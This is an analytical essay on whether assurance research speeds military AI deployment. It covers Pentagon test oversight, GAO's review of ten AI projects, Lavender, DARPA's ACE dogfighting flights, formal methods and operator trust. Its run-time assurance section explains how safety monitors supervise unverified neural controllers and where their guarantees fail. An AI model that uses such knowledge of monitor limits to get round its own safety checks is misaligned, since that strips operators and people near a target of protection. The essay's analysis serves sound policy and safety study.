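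The armed services carry out most operational tests themselves. The central office oversees their plans and reports the results to Congress, so cutting its staff mainly reduces independent scrutiny. This could slow fielding or speed it up. If a programme still needs the office's approval, a smaller staff may take longer to give it, and a lack of assurance would then hold the programme back more than before. If officials instead accept less thorough tests, systems will be fielded sooner, with less evidence from testing. Less thorough tests seem more likely, given the January strategy.

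### Systems already in use

The Pentagon has adopted AI office software with very little delay. In December 2025 it launched GenAI.mil, which gives its personnel access to commercial language models. Emil Michael, the under secretary for research and engineering, said the platform had 80,000 users that month and 1.5 million by June 2026, out of a workforce of about 3.5 million, according to ChatAI's *The Pentagon Turns to AI to Draft Congressional Reports*. Fortune (2026) reported that Michael also told an audience AI could draft a report to Congress in five hours, when staff would otherwise need 200. An error in such a draft might mislead Congress but would rarely cause deaths, so the growth of GenAI.mil is weak evidence about whether a lack of assurance holds back AI in weapons.

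Targeting software is more relevant, and it is also already in use. In March 2026 the deputy secretary made Maven Smart System, which supports intelligence work and targeting, a formal programme of record. On the first day of the 2026 war with Iran, US forces used an Anthropic chatbot to identify almost a thousand targets, according to Washington Post reporting relayed by RTVI. Anthropic has refused on reliability grounds to let its models control fully autonomous weapons, but they were still used to select targets with a human in charge. These reports don't establish how much testing the targeting software went through beforehand, but they do show that commanders used a language model despite the unsolved problem of predicting such models, which the White House had described a year earlier.

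The most detailed account of a military accepting errors is Yuval Abraham's 2024 report in *+972 Magazine*, based on interviews with six anonymous Israeli intelligence officers. It describes Lavender, a system that rates how likely people in Gaza are to be militants. The officers said that about two weeks into the war, intelligence staff checked several hundred of its selections, chosen at random, by hand and found about 90% of them correct. They said the army then authorised sweeping use of the system. Officers described spending around 20 seconds on each target, mostly to confirm that it was a man. The Israeli army disputes the account and says Lavender is only a database for cross-referencing intelligence.

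If Abraham's account is right, the army did have some evidence of how often the system was wrong. Suppose the staff checked 300 selections and found 30 mistakes. They could then say with 95% confidence that the true error rate was between about 7% and 14%. So commanders would have known the error rate fairly well when they went ahead, at least by their own definition of a militant. An army with a stricter limit on errors could have stopped because of the same sample.

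Wide use came after the check, which fits the critics' premise. But the check required only a few hundred selections and some staff time. If a military wants no more assurance than that, it doesn't need a research programme, and researchers who withhold their work won't delay it much.

Software that recognises targets and helps drones navigate is already routine in Ukraine, according to CSIS. The think tank is less clear about full autonomy. In one passage it says that nobody has fielded a drone that does everything for itself, although Russia has come closest. In another it says that Russia is already fielding fully autonomous systems. It also says that Russia works without the West's ethical and regulatory limits, so a lack of assurance presumably holds Russia back less than it does Western countries.

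American diplomacy has also moved away from requiring reliability. RTVI, citing the Washington Post, reports that American and Russian diplomats had several requirements removed from a draft text on autonomous weapons at talks in Geneva that ended on 4 September 2026, including that the weapons work predictably and reliably and that a human check targets chosen by AI before a strike. The text is only advisory so far, and a government can reject an international rule while keeping a similar one at home. Still, a government that required reliability before fielding weapons would have had less reason to object to those words.

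### What GAO found in ten projects

GAO's review is a rare source of evidence on how individual projects handle these questions. It surveyed ten parts of the department and asked each about one AI use case. They were the Army, Navy, Air Force, Space Force, Marine Corps, Special Operations Command, Cyber Command and three defence agencies, according to Bot Mutiny's *Pentagon Responsible AI* (2026). The projects included tools to identify targets, process surveillance and support tactical decisions. The survey ran from 12 June to 14 August 2025, according to EconoTimes' *GAO Finds Uneven Oversight Across 10 Pentagon AI Use Cases* (2026).

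The department had reported 378 AI use cases by February 2026, and officials thought the real total was higher. GAO compared ten selected cases with six "tenets" of responsible AI from a 2021 memo, which cover matters such as governance, verification and monitoring. It cautions that these ten cases can't show how common its findings are.

| What officials reported | Number out of 10 |
|---|---|
| At least one step to apply the governance tenet | 10 |
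| An oversight body established or begun in guidance | 9 |
| Continuous monitoring of outputs after deployment | 7 (the other 3 did not know) |
| Risks identified in operational use | 6 |
| Requirements not aligned with the tenets | 4 |

The six projects with identified risks aren't necessarily more worrying than the other four. Any weapon carries some risk in operation, so a team that has identified some has at least looked. The four teams that had identified none may have had safe systems or may not have looked hard enough. In *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows*, a story from the US broadcaster NPR published by KJZZ, Alissa Czyz, who directed the review, explained that some of the ten projects were also at an early stage.

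The four cases whose requirements didn't align with the tenets matter most for the premise. Requirements set out what a system has to do for the department to accept it, so officials who leave the tenets out are unlikely to hold a system back for failing to meet them. Czyz notes that the tenets come from a memo, not a binding department instruction. The officials answered the survey months before the January strategy, so the strategy can't explain their answers.

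GAO did find that evidence was sometimes hard to get. The Marine Corps said that tools for responsible AI weren't available on classified networks, and the Air Force said that it could learn too little about the data and algorithms behind suppliers' proprietary models. These gaps in assurance show that a lack of assurance holds back military AI only if they delayed a system. Neither answer describes a delay.

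The department has also put few people on the problem. In 2023 it authorised ten positions in the Responsible AI Division but had filled only three by February 2026. Officials said they were unlikely to fill the rest while the office was being restructured. The coordinating council didn't meet from late 2024 until August 2025, and 29 of the Pathway's 64 lines of effort were still incomplete in April 2026. The department agreed with GAO that it should address the staffing and give the council a charter, but according to KJZZ, it had done neither by 22 October.

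If the department's leaders believed that a lack of assurance was the main obstacle to fielding AI, they would have an obvious motive to fill the seven vacant posts. The vacancies suggest that they either doubt this or had more pressing concerns. Reorganisation is a reasonable excuse for some of the delay, but the department launched GenAI.mil to its entire workforce in the same period.

### Delays with other causes

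Some American systems are late for reasons that have little to do with assurance. CSIS compares US battlefield software with Delta, the Ukrainian system that combines drone video, satellite images and other reports on one map. Volunteers started Delta in 2016 as a digital map for soldiers in the Donbas, and it grew as front-line units asked for more. In the United States, each service is building its own similar system, and much of the work goes into making old equipment exchange data. Drone makers make this harder by supplying control software that handles only their own products.

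The think tank's analysts blame the American lag on this fragmented approach, not on a lack of money, talent or industrial capacity. They do list better evaluation of autonomous systems among five principles for catching up. They have some reason to stress fragmentation, since they are arguing for a particular reorganisation, and they don't estimate how much each cause contributes. Their account is still a problem for the premise, because better assurance wouldn't make incompatible systems work together.

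### Where the premise holds

A lack of assurance is most likely to hold back military AI where a failure is sudden, visible and harmful to the force itself. A drone boat that rams another boat, or an aircraft that crashes, can stop a programme even if the secretary is calling for speed. DARPA kept safety pilots on board when machine-learning software flew a fighter jet in its air combat trials. The largest programmes also face operational tests that the Barrier Removal Board can't waive. For such systems, research that makes failures rarer, or shows convincingly that they are rare, probably helps militaries field them sooner.

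How much a lack of assurance holds back autonomous weapons in general depends on whether the department enforces its own review. Under Directive 3000.09, missing evidence is a reason to refuse approval, but officials can waive the review and are rewriting the directive. A lack of assurance probably held these weapons back more in 2022 than it does now. A serious accident with one could make officials cautious again.

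The premise is weakest for decision-support software and fails for office tools. Forces already use both, and if the reports about Lavender are accurate, a quick check and a generous error limit can be enough for an army to rely on a targeting system. This may be because mistakes in these systems are harder to see and a wrongly recommended target usually harms people other than the users, but with so few cases that is only a plausible guess. If it is right, the drone recogniser in the earlier example would probably go into service with or without a good assurance case. An assurance researcher who refused to work on it would do little to delay it, and the operator might never learn that it mistakes combine harvesters for tanks.

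## From assurance research to fielded aircraft and software

When missing evidence does delay a system, research shortens the delay only if somebody uses the results. The fielding of a system after a research programme is weak evidence for the critics' second premise, that defence-funded research removes the obstacle, because other engineers may have solved the problem independently. Better evidence would be that the fielded system uses a component from the research, or that officials approved the system because of the research findings.

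Military aviation is a good place to look for such evidence, because a lack of assurance probably matters more for aircraft than for software that recommends targets, and because the US Air Force and DARPA have described their test flights in some detail.

### How run-time assurance works

Nobody can test a neural network in every situation it will meet. Run-time assurance gets around this by checking the network's commands while it operates. A verified monitor watches the unverified controller, and a simpler, verified backup takes over when a command would break a safety limit. Hobbs, Mote and colleagues (2021), in *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems*, a tutorial led by a US Air Force researcher, describe several designs. The simplest repeats four steps throughout a flight:

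1. The primary controller, for example a neural network flying a jet, proposes a command.
2. The monitor uses a model of the aircraft to predict where that command would take it in the next short interval.
3. The monitor checks whether the predicted state lies in the safe set, meaning the states from which the backup can still keep the aircraft within its limits.
4. If it does, the command goes through unchanged. If it doesn't, the aircraft gets the backup's command instead.

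*A Universal Framework for Generalized Run Time Assurance with JAX Automatic Differentiation* (2022) gives the rule as a formula. In simplified notation, the aircraft receives the proposed command *d* when the predicted state *x*⁺ is in the safe set *S*, and the backup's command *b* otherwise.

The safe set excludes states in which nothing has gone wrong yet but failure is already unavoidable. Hobbs and colleagues give the example of a car two feet from a wall at 100 miles per hour, which hasn't crashed but certainly will. A vehicle moving in a straight line with speed *v* and maximum deceleration *a* needs a distance of *v*²/(2*a*) to stop, so it is safe only if it has at least that much room.

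Suppose a jet is sinking at 200 metres per second and can pull up with a net upward acceleration of at most 40 metres per second squared. (These figures are invented, and they ignore the time it takes to roll level.) It needs 200²/(2 × 40) = 500 metres to stop sinking. At 515 metres, the neural network's next command would keep the jet descending for another tenth of a second, to 495 metres, which is too low to pull up in time. The backup therefore takes over immediately, and the jet levels out 15 metres above the ground. A real system would leave a larger margin.

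Some designs adjust the command gradually instead of switching. *Safety Guardrails in the Sky* (2026) reports tests of one on the X-62A, a modified F-16 that the Air Force uses to try out autonomy software. The system passed all 14 test points in September 2024, including some in which the pilot deliberately pushed the aircraft towards its limits. A human pilot gave the commands, so the tests don't directly show how the system would handle a neural network's commands.

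In theory, that shouldn't matter. If the model of the aircraft is right, the guarantee holds for any primary controller, however badly it behaves, so engineers can retrain the network without verifying the monitor again. That would greatly help an office trying to field new models within 30 days, as Hegseth's strategy demands. Hobbs and colleagues write that verification and certification are the largest barriers to using autonomous control in safety-critical systems such as passenger aircraft, and they present run-time assurance as a near-term path to certification. Here, people who do the research come very close to stating the critics' second premise. Hobbs and colleagues add that engineers still need some confidence in the primary controller, even with a monitor.

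The guarantee fails if the real aircraft behaves very differently from the model, as it might after battle damage. It may also depend on how other aircraft behave. *Systems Theoretic Process Analysis of a Run Time Assured Neural Network Control* (2022) examined the hazards of a planned test in which a neural network would fly as wingman to another aircraft. Testers would plan every scenario beforehand, try it in simulation, and have a safety pilot ready to take control. The system had to keep the flight safe for "reasonable" manoeuvres by the lead aircraft, but an enemy pilot would have no reason to keep to those.

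A runtime monitor can enforce a limit only if engineers have defined it in terms of things the monitor can measure. *Mission-Level Runtime Assurance Framework for Autonomous Driving* (2026) notes that most work in the field covers vehicle safety, such as avoiding collisions, rather than whether a high-level command makes sense. It proposes checks on whether a car can still reach its checkpoints, stay out of restricted areas and keep within its remaining budget.

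Even checks like those wouldn't confirm that an armed drone has the right target. A monitor could keep the drone inside an area, or stop it firing when a friendly aircraft with a known position is in the way. To prevent a strike on a civilian vehicle, the monitor would have to rely on the unverified recogniser to identify which vehicles are civilian. Run-time assurance therefore protects the aircraft and the people near it much better than it protects people near the target.

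### Auto GCAS

In May 2016 a student pilot passed out over Arizona during a turn at nearly nine times the force of gravity. His F-16 fell from over 17,000 feet to under 8,000 in less than ten seconds. As his instructor shouted over the radio for the third time for him to recover, the automatic ground-collision system, Auto GCAS, rolled the jet level and pulled it up less than 3,000 feet above the ground. Hobbs and colleagues use the incident to introduce run-time assurance, treating the pilot as the unverified controller.

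The Air Force Research Laboratory (AFRL) developed the system with Lockheed Martin. It uses GPS and a digital terrain map to check the ground along the aircraft's projected path, and starts a recovery only at the last instant. Air & Space Forces Magazine reported in 2016 that the system had saved four pilots. AFRL's *Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance*, an undated page, lists 12 pilots and 11 aircraft saved since September 2014. AFRL says that 75% of F-16 deaths happen when a pilot flies a working aircraft into the ground, and that the system can prevent 98% of those. If both of the developer's estimates are right, the system could prevent almost three-quarters of F-16 deaths.

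This is the clearest case of defence research reaching operational forces. The laboratory helped build the system, and the Air Force installed it. In the 2016 incident, probably nothing else would have saved the unconscious pilot. The system was installed on the F-35 in 2019.

But Auto GCAS only partly supports the critics' premise. The F-16 had been in service for decades without it, so it didn't remove an obstacle to fielding. Saving pilots and aircraft for later missions is a military benefit, but a much smaller one than putting a new kind of weapon into service.

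The F-16's collision-avoidance system saved pilots, and it may have had a larger effect later by making it easier to let software fly a fighter in combat. James Valpiani, then commandant of the Air Force Test Pilot School, said that the autonomy in the X-62A's dogfights built on efforts such as this system, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *First AI Dogfights Focus on Safety, Building for CCA Applications*. In his slides *Calibrated Trust vs Blind Faith*, Javorsek (2022), the first manager of DARPA's dogfighting programme, lists the system among the pilot-assistance features that could come before full autonomy in combat. He notes that carmakers release such features one at a time to build trust. Neither man identifies a specific component that carried over, so the connection could be as loose as a shared design approach.

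### Air Combat Evolution and pilots' trust

DARPA started its Air Combat Evolution (ACE) programme in 2019. Its declared aim was to increase "warfighter trust in autonomous combat technology", according to DARPA's *Training AI to Win a Dogfight* (2019). The agency expected dogfights to be rare in future wars, but chose them for ACE because new fighter pilots learn to trust each other by practising them, and they have a clear objective and a measurable outcome. A pilot who had seen AI handle a dogfight might be willing to leave other fighting to uncrewed aircraft and concentrate on directing the battle.

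The programme also had a plain military purpose. According to DARPA's *ACE* page, a single pilot could "increase lethality" by directing several uncrewed aircraft. The programme set out to "measure, calibrate, increase, and predict" trust. Calibrating trust can conflict with increasing it, because pilots who already trust an AI more than it deserves would need to trust it less.

The first public result came in August 2020, when eight teams entered AI agents in the AlphaDogfight Trials, a contest between simulated F-16s. The winning agent, built by the small company Heron Systems, then beat an experienced F-16 pilot 5–0. Aviation Week's *DARPA: AI’s Dogfighting Win Shows Potential For Teaming With Humans* attributes the agent's precise control to reinforcement learning, a form of trial-and-error training, on at least 4 billion examples. At the first trial, in late 2019, the agents had struggled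 even to fly the aircraft.

Dan Javorsek, the programme's manager, said the goal was to "earn the respect of a fighter pilot" (DARPA, *AlphaDogfight Trials Foreshadow Future of Human-Machine Symbiosis*, 2020). This was trust-building in the sense used earlier, because a win in a simulator might impress pilots but gave little evidence of whether the software was safe in a real aircraft. Javorsek called the simulation a "limited environment".

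The next simulations, in 2021, added missiles and more aircraft. They were also more relevant to safety, because they restricted when an agent could fire, to prevent it from shooting down its own side. Javorsek said this would help build trust in the algorithms, according to The War Zone's *AI-Controlled F-16s Are Now Working As A Team In DARPA's Virtual Dogfights*. Pilots would have had good reason to distrust an agent that kept breaking the restrictions.

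Researchers also measured trust in live flight. In *Towards Human Objective Real-Time Trust of Autonomy Measures for Combat Aviation*, Highland, Schnell and colleagues (2022) had nine pilots take part in nine combat scenarios. In each one, an autonomous agent controlled the pilot's own aircraft in a dogfight while the pilot managed a wider mission and monitored the agent. The researchers recorded eye movements, mental workload and performance on the mission task, and checked three signs of trust against the pilots' own ratings. The table adds a possible alternative explanation for each sign.

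| Measure | Sign of trust | What else could explain it |
|---|---|---|
| Disengagement | The pilot leaves the agent in control | The pilot is too busy to notice a problem |
| Cross-checking | The pilot seldom checks on the agent | The mission task is absorbing |
| Mental workload | The pilot stays relaxed while the agent fights | The manoeuvre is an easy one |

The study did not establish whether the pilots trusted the agent too much, too little or about the right amount, and left that for later work. Researchers would need to compare the agent's reliability in each scenario with what the pilots did. Without that comparison, a programme can show that trust has risen but not whether the agent is reliable enough to justify the increase.

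Other ACE researchers tried to change trust as well as measure it. One contractor, SoarTech, tested a display that showed pilots how trustworthy the AI was, according to Halldale's *DARPA Selects SoarTech to Measure Human* (2021). Smith and Schnell (2026), in *Calibrating Pilot Awareness in Autonomous Combat Aircraft*, gave pilots a system that guided how they divided their attention between the autonomy and other tasks. Trust and task performance rose and workload fell, but the autonomy only appeared to be flying the aircraft.

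### The X-62A flights

In December 2022, AI agents flew the X-62A for the first time. EpiSci, PhysicsAI, Shield AI, and the Johns Hopkins Applied Physics Laboratory supplied the agents. The agents fought simulated opponents with simulated weapons, while a safety pilot sat on board to take control if anything went wrong. DARPA's *ACE Program’s AI Agents Transition from Simulation to Live Flight* (2023) reports no major problems but some differences from the simulation results.

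The original plan was to fly smaller aircraft first. Lieutenant Colonel Ryan Hefron, who had taken over the programme, said using the X-62A let his team skip that phase and save "a year or more". This is good evidence that a safe way of testing can speed up development, though it concerns the pace of an experiment, not when a weapon enters service.

In September 2023, the X-62A flew against an F-16 with a human pilot. The teams began with defensive manoeuvres before progressing to head-on engagements in which the aircraft came within 2,000 feet of each other at 1,200 miles per hour. *USAF Test Pilot School and DARPA announce breakthrough in aerospace machine learning* (Kohler, 2024) reports that the teams made more than 100,000 lines of changes to flight-critical software across 21 test flights in less than a year.

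The teams could change the software so quickly because the aircraft's protection didn't depend on it. Bill Gray, the school's chief test pilot, told The Air Current that the X-62A's "safety trips" protected it very well, so his team didn't change them. He called the AI agents "completely unproven", but said each test was no riskier than normal F-16 flying. This is the reasoning behind run-time assurance, and it is the programme's clearest causal link between assurance and faster AI testing. Without independent protection, the school would presumably have had to examine each new version much more carefully before flying it.

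Safety and fighting ability can be closely linked. Pilots recommended a rule of thumb for how fast to close on an opponent at a given range, to steady the aircraft while it used its gun. Engineers built the rule into the AI's training, and Shield AI's *Autonomy for the World* claims that precision and safety improved together. Critics and supporters could each cite this as evidence for their view.

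The safety pilots never had to disengage the AI during the dogfights, which is encouraging but limited evidence of reliability. Even if all 21 flights had been dogfights with unchanged software, a clean record would show with 95% confidence only that pilots would have to disengage the AI on fewer than about 13% of flights. The software changed constantly, so the flights weren't repeated trials of one system. Officials also refused to say how often the AI won, so outsiders can't tell how well it fought, or whether it flew safely by fighting cautiously.

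Javorsek had already pointed out how little flying the Air Force could do. It had one X-62A and very few flight hours, whereas his slides cite an estimate that a self-driving car would need 275 million miles to show that it is at least as trustworthy as a human driver. He proposed counting hours per disengagement across whole squadrons, with pilots on board, as carmakers count miles per disengagement.

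The flights also did not open a route to formal approval. In April 2024 Valpiani said there was still no way to obtain flight certification for an aircraft controlled by machine learning, according to Breaking Defense's *In a ‘world first,’ DARPA project demonstrates AI dogfighting in real jet*. By then the programme had shown that AI could fly a fighter safely under close supervision, but it had not produced the kind of evidence a regulator would need to remove that supervision.

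### What later programmes took from ACE

The strongest link is to VENOM, a joint Air Force and DARPA effort to convert ordinary F-16s for autonomy testing. It began under ACE, and ACE contractors designed the kit that lets a pilot switch between human and AI control. According to DARPA (2026), one of these jets was flying under AI control at Eglin Air Force Base in July 2026, with a pilot on board. The conversion leaves the jet's core software unchanged, so the Air Force is no longer limited to its single X-62A. But VENOM aircraft are still testbeds and are not in service as combat aircraft.

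They will next serve DARPA's Artificial Intelligence Reinforcements (AIR) programme, which aims at multi-aircraft combat beyond visual range. AIR continues some of ACE's work but has a more openly military purpose. Shephard Media's *BAE Systems wins $4 million in DARPA cash for AI programme* contrasts ACE's aim of raising and predicting trust with AIR's pursuit of "dominant tactical autonomy". Valpiani, who managed AIR until July 2026, said it would help field "war-winning capabilities". He also said, seven years into DARPA's work on trust in air combat, that many hard questions remained about whether combat AI would perform well and deserve trust in the confusion of real war.

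ACE's link to the XQ-58A Valkyrie, an uncrewed aircraft that AI flew in 2023, is weaker than the timing suggests. AFRL's own Autonomous Air Combat Operations team wrote the Valkyrie's algorithms and refined them in simulation, in ground tests and on the X-62A, according to GovCIO Media's *DOD is Standing Up a Pilot Center to Help Assess AI Trustworthiness*. Popular Science's *Why DARPA put AI at the controls of a fighter jet* reports that AFRL and DARPA shared about a dozen X-62A flights in December 2022, when DARPA tested close combat and AFRL tested fights beyond visual range. The Valkyrie therefore benefited from the same test aircraft, but these accounts don't show that it used ACE's software or its research on trust. AFRL also paid for much of the X-62A's modification, so the Valkyrie would have had some of that benefit without ACE.

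The fielding programme that matters most is Collaborative Combat Aircraft (CCA), the Air Force's plan for drones that fight alongside crewed jets. The service has planned to deliver more than 1,000 of them. DARPA says the capabilities developed under AIR will "ultimately" support CCA, which is a prediction about a programme still under way. As of August 2026, the Air Force might decide that year which companies would continue in CCA's second round, according to Defense Daily's *X-62A VISTA Used AI For Practice Air-To-Air Intercepts*.

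The timing suggests that the Air Force didn't wait for ACE's findings before committing to CCA. In 2023, it requested $5.8 billion over five years for the programme, when ACE had yet to finish its trust-calibration flights. ACE could still affect how much the drones do on their own and how soon commanders use them freely. It may also have made the budget request more persuasive, but nobody involved appears to have said so.

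The X-62A also tested only part of what a combat drone would need. *Training Environment for High Performance Reinforcement Learning* (2025) pointed out that its testing lacked real sensors and contested conditions, and cost too much and took too long to support plans for over 1,000 drones. The Air Force has since filled the sensor gap. In April 2026, an AI agent on the X-62A used a real infrared sensor to carry out 27 practice intercepts of a T-38 jet in eight flights, according to Lockheed Martin's *Skunk Works® Advances Sensor-Powered AI Fighter Intercept* (2026). EIN Presswire's *X-62 VISTA sets precedents with Mission Systems Upgrades* reports that testers also tried stricter safety rules to keep an autonomous aircraft within user-set limits. By September, according to Aviation Week's *DARPA Prepares To Tackle Next CCA Autonomy Challenge*, AI was routinely flying mock dogfights within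 visual range, and combat at longer range was the next step.

ACE therefore supports the second premise for test aircraft more than for fielded ones. Its equipment, contractors and methods of loading new software quickly have helped later development. Its work on measuring trust, the part closest to assurance research, has had much less visible effect. No combat aircraft is known to have been approved on the basis of pilots' eye movements or workload, and in 2026 researchers were still studying how to direct pilots' attention. A critic could say that the programme used trust as a label for building capability. The trust research may also matter later, when pilots have to decide how closely to watch a group of drones.

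### Formal methods

DARPA's work on formal methods had a different outcome. Formal methods use mathematical proof to show that software meets a specification. Ordinary testing can cover only some inputs. A program that reads two 32-bit numbers has about 18 billion billion possible inputs, and testing them all at a billion per second would take almost 600 years. A proof covers every input, if the specification and the assumptions about the computer are right.

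The agency's High-Assurance Cyber Military Systems programme (HACMS) ran from 2012 to 2016. It applied these methods to a small quadcopter and then to Boeing's autonomous helicopter, the Unmanned Little Bird. A red team of hackers tried to break into the helicopter during a 2017 demonstration and failed, according to *DARPA touts ‘formal methods’ for nipping cyber disasters in the bud* (Albon, 2025). The failed attack is weaker evidence of security than a proof, since other hackers might have succeeded, but it tested whether the proof's assumptions held on a real machine.

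Some of DARPA's formal-methods tools reached programmes of record, the Pentagon's established acquisition programmes, but Albon reports that adoption was limited. Eight years after the demonstration, DARPA officials were still urging programme managers to take up unused tools. Kathleen Fisher, who directed the responsible office, blamed "learned helplessness" and said that the Pentagon waits for an attack and then spends billions of dollars on repairs. Programme managers should have been eager to use the tools if a lack of assurance were holding these systems back.

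Fisher was promoting her agency's tools, so she had reason to blame attitudes rather than the difficulty of using them. Formal methods can take a lot of expert labour, and DARPA has run further programmes to make them more usable, including one that finds flaws in parsers, the software that converts data into a usable format. Whether attitudes or difficulty stopped people from using the research, the department kept fielding software without the stronger assurance that DARPA had shown to be possible.

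The result only partly applies to AI. Engineers can specify that a program must never accept an unauthorised command, but nobody has a complete mathematical specification of what a tank looks like. Formal methods could protect the computer that runs a target recogniser, or verify a run-time monitor, without preventing the recogniser's mistakes, so a drone with perfectly secure software could still mistake a combine harvester for a tank and fire at it.

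### Civilian uses

Civilian benefits would count against the critics' conclusion that defence-funded assurance mainly adds military capability. Formal methods seem well suited to provide such benefits, because civilian software has the same kinds of flaws. Albon's examples are mostly civilian. The NotPetya cyberattack of 2017 destroyed 50,000 computers at the shipping company Maersk in seven minutes, and a faulty CrowdStrike update in 2024 delayed thousands of flights. These cases show a need for better methods, but not that DARPA's own tools have met it.

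Civilian research already includes run-time assurance. Ancel (2024) describes NASA flight tests of drones for use over cities, with a safety system that runs independently of the unassured autopilot and estimates risk during flight. If something goes wrong, the system can carry out an emergency plan automatically or through a pilot. Hobbs and colleagues also list applications to cars, walking robots, air traffic control and spacecraft. Keeping a delivery drone from falling removes most of the danger it poses to people on the ground. Assurance rarely does this for military drones, because an armed drone poses a greater danger to the people below when it works as intended.

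It is much harder to say how much of this civilian work depends on defence money. Air Force researchers publish openly, so civilian engineers can use their methods for free, but similar methods in the two fields don't show who learned from whom. ACE's supporters expect it to benefit commercial aviation too, but airlines can't yet benefit much because there is no way to certify machine learning for flight control.

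Some ideas have also moved from civilian engineering into the military. Javorsek proposed counting disengagements, a measure he took from self-driving cars, whose developers had far more data than the Air Force. By January 2020, Waymo's cars had driven 20 million miles on public roads, according to his slides. The Air Force could have borrowed that measure from the car industry even if DARPA had never paid anyone to study trust in autonomous aircraft.

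## More trust or better-judged trust

DARPA's work on AI dogfighting aimed both to increase pilots' trust and to calibrate it. The critics' argument fits the first aim much better than the second. Research that helps operators rely on a system only when it is right should reduce mistakes, and may sometimes reduce use.

### Counting the errors

Suppose the drone's recogniser labels 1,000 vehicles as armoured or civilian and gets 900 right. (The figures are again invented.) In clear air it labels 800 vehicles and gets 98% right, making 16 errors. In dust it labels 200 and gets 58% right, making 84 errors. The operator can also ignore the label and judge from the video and radio reports, which gives the right answer 80% of the time in either condition.

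| How the operator uses the labels | Labels accepted | Errors in clear air | Errors in dust | All errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accepts all of them | 100% | 16 | 84 | 100 |
| Ignores all of them | 0% | 160 | 40 | 200 |
| Accepts 80% at random | 80% | 45 | 75 | 120 |
| Accepts them in clear air, ignores them in dust | 80% | 16 | 40 | 56 |

The last operator has calibrated trust. The operator who accepts labels at random relies on the recogniser just as often but makes more than twice as many errors, so a researcher who recorded only the acceptance rate couldn't tell the two apart.

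Whether raising trust helps depends on which labels the operator already accepts. Persuading someone who ignores every label to accept them all would cut errors from 200 to 100. Persuading the calibrated operator to do the same would raise errors from 56 to 100. Accepting 100 more labels in clear air prevents 18 errors, while accepting 100 more in dust causes 22.

The operator can judge when to rely on the recogniser here only because somebody has measured how it performs in dust and told them. Many weaknesses are harder to spot. If the recogniser fails on combine harvesters, the operator can't tell from the weather and would probably make more than 56 errors.

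Calibrated trust also makes the drone a better weapon, since it keeps the operator from missing some tanks. But knowing when to trust the drone gives a commander a reason to keep it on the ground on dusty days, which a general rise in trust does not.

### Too much trust and too little

Automation bias is the tendency to rely on an automated system more than its reliability warrants. Algorithm aversion is the opposite problem, rejecting a system's advice despite evidence that the system is reliable. In *Trust in Automation*, Lee and See (2004) discussed these problems as misuse and disuse, and suggested that both may depend partly on feelings such as trust.

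The Patriot air-defence system is a well-known case of too much trust. During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, American Patriot batteries shot down a British Tornado and a US Navy F/A-18, killing three people. *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (Horowitz and Kahn, 2023) attributes the accidents partly to failures in the system's automated tracking and in its equipment for telling friendly aircraft from enemy missiles. It describes a cascade of human and machine failures that began with an error in an automated decision aid. Organisational practice made the failures worse by defaulting towards the automated settings.

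So the excessive trust was partly in the procedures. A crew member who privately doubted the system would still have had to depart from normal practice to act on that doubt, and a survey of how crews felt about the Patriot could have missed the problem. Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026) make a similar point about targeting software in *What is Human in Judgment?* They say that if standard procedures tell staff to trust an algorithm more than its accuracy warrants, the fault lies with the senior officers who wrote them.

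They apply this reasoning to Lavender, the Israeli system described earlier. They think the early reports that officers had only seconds to check each target were probably wrong, and that Israel's use of the system reflected the confidence levels that commanders accepted. If so, teaching the officers to be more sceptical would have changed little, because their commanders had chosen the error rate.

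Too little trust can be even deadlier. In 1988 the cruiser USS Vincennes shot down Iran Air Flight 655, killing all 290 people on board. According to Kahn and colleagues, the ship's Aegis combat system had correctly identified the plane as a civilian airliner, but the crew, under extreme stress, relied on their own mistaken judgement instead. A training programme that only made crews more suspicious of automation would make this kind of accident more likely.

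### Who defines "trustworthy"

Plummer (2025) argues that what counts as trustworthy AI in a military will depend on who gets to define it. Plummer, a former Army officer and Pentagon official who now works for the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, wrote the article, *Warfighters, Not Engineers, Decide What AI Can Be Trusted*, for the defence website War on the Rocks.

Plummer expects the Pentagon's engineers to define trustworthiness as technical assurance, such as resistance to tampering and independent verification. Lawyers, political appointees and compliance officers would ask for explanations and some form of human control. Operators would measure it by how widely troops use the system. He thinks the operators' definition should take priority and the others should support it.

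Plummer warns that the engineers' definition could lead to secure but brittle systems or, if assurance proves too hard to achieve, to large investments in systems "that can never be fully fielded". His warning is close to the critics' first premise, except that he regards the delay as a problem to solve.

Some of his tests for operator trust assess the system itself, by asking whether it works over poor communication links, reduces the operator's mental load, and fails gracefully. But he also wants Congress to require an assessment, before production, of whether operators trust the system enough to use it under pressure. That requirement could speed up fielding, but it could also slow it, because operators could reject a bad system that had passed every laboratory test.

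This approach is weak because operators can only judge what they can see. Operators will soon notice a radio that overheats, but the drone's operator may never find out what a wrongly labelled vehicle really was. If adoption is the measure, the operator who accepts every label looks best, despite making 100 errors when the calibrated operator makes 56. Hegseth's AI strategy has much the same problem because it bases funding partly on how much people use a system.

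Developers often use "trust" in the operators' sense. MIT Lincoln Laboratory is building a tool that lets pilots question an AI after a mission about a drone's flight. The tool is for the Air Force unit trying to field Collaborative Combat Aircraft faster. The project's leader says it "will only be adopted if warfighters trust it". The tool could also lower pilots' trust in the drone if its answers show that the drone made mistakes.

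The link between trust and firing a weapon can be more direct. In September 2026 Michael Hiatt, technology chief of the counter-drone company Epirus, told a conference that an airman who knows a weapon will work can "push that button", Barrett reported in Military Times. Hiatt expected humans to start inside the decision loop and eventually move outside it.

### Willingness to delegate

DARPA's In the Moment programme studies whether people will hand difficult decisions to an algorithm. It began with battlefield triage, the choice of which wounded people to treat first. *DARPA's In the Moment (ITM) Program* (Turek, 2024) defines trust as a human's willingness to delegate such decisions, and contrasts it with technical measures such as error rate. The contrast makes sense because the programme chose cases in which experts disagree about the right answer, so researchers cannot count errors.

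The method has roughly four steps:

1. A medic works through triage scenarios, and researchers score the medic's priorities. One score, "merit focus", reflects how much a patient's moral responsibility for the situation matters. Another, "affiliation focus", reflects how far the medic favours patients from the same unit.
2. Engineers set an algorithm to match a chosen profile. In the version that Kitware's *Ethical, Explainable AI in Action* describes, a language model rates each option on these attributes, and a simple calculation picks the option closest to the profile.
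3. The medic reads the decisions of several algorithms, some closer to the medic's own priorities than others, and rates how far each deserves trust.
4. The medic chooses which of them to delegate to.

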